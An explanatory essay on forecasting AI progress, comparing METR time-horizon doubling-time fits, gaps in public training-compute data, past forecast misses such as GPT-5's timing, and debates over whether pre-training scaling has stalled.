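### Two forecasts from the same table

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. It also gives several doubling times, depending on which models the fit includes.

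| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon a year after 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three forecasts start from the same model and assume steady exponential growth, but the highest, 93 hours, is nearly five times the lowest, 19 hours. In working time, that is more than two weeks compared with about two and a half days. Choosing among the forecasts requires judging whether the causes of the faster recent growth will last.

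Changing the test tasks also changed the measured trend. When METR added new tasks for the January update, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Horizon estimates for the same, unchanged models fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. With the old figures, the same calculation for a year ahead gives about 49 hours instead of 93.

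In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. From a later results file, Poleg gives doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, so these two trends barely changed. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks could not be used to check forecasts of 19 or 93 hours.

### The missing compute figures

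A forecaster could try to relate METR's horizons to training compute instead of calendar time. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to make such a forecast but found the public data could not support it. He collected records for 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon.

The missing data differ between open and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters are public, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. A forecaster who fits a curve to the seven systems with both figures has to assume they are typical, even though companies became more secretive as their models improved.

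Of the 71 measurements and similar results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR, so an error in METR's tasks or methods would affect most of the evidence. Costa also compared METR's old and new test suites on seven models. When a score doubled on the old scale, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

Costa chose the 62 systems himself and does not claim that they represent all AI models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have private records of their own compute and test results, so his audit shows only what outsiders can infer.

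### How dated forecasts have turned out

Forecasts have placed AI progress both too early and too late. According to Epoch AI, many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. The 2021 forecasts for MMLU were too cautious, since Chinchilla passed the score predicted for June 2023 about 15 months early.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described a more recent underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Early in 2026, a month after making her forecasts for the year, she already thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative. She noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

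METR later estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Growth from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to 16 hours would have taken about ten months at the 196.5-day doubling time and less than five at the 88.6-day one. The recent 88.6-day trend was therefore much closer to what METR found. But this is a single result at the edge of what METR can measure, and it doesn't show that the most recent trend is generally the best one to extrapolate.

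A missed date also doesn't show which premise failed. GPT-5 could be late because chips were scarce, because early versions disappointed, or because OpenAI gave the name to a different model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. Forecasters would learn more from their mistakes if they published separate predictions for compute, loss, ability and release date.

### Claims that scaling is ending

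In late 2024, news reports claimed that larger pre-training runs no longer brought sufficient returns. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025, and according to You, OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* reports that some people in Washington concluded after GPT-5's release that AI would not improve much further, but it describes GPT-5 as a very good set of models.

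"Scaling is ending" can mean that loss no longer follows the curve, that further reductions in loss cost more than they are worth, or that AI has stopped improving. The evidence is different for each claim.

There is little public evidence that GPT-4.5's loss departed from the predicted curve. OpenAI has not published a predicted loss that outsiders could check against the result. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used benchmark scores instead. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences in method between them were probably small. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and it did at least as well as a trend fitted to the Llama models predicted for that compute. People could be disappointed by a model that was on trend, because by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula a tenfold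 increase in compute removes only about 30% of the excess loss. GPT-4.5's users were also comparing it with models that had gained from reinforcement learning as well.

The claim about cost was right for a time, because reinforcement learning offered larger gains for much less money. Companies therefore had good reason to delay bigger pre-training runs. Transformer adds that Grok 4, which xAI had pre-trained on more data than any other model, did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without its competitors' better algorithms.

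AI kept improving, contrary to the claim that it had stopped. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying work on a model because it might be too capable. But these improvements are weak evidence for the old scaling laws, because much of the progress came from new methods.

It is still unclear whether much larger pre-training runs are worth making. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If companies keep withholding their compute figures, outsiders may be unable to check either forecast.
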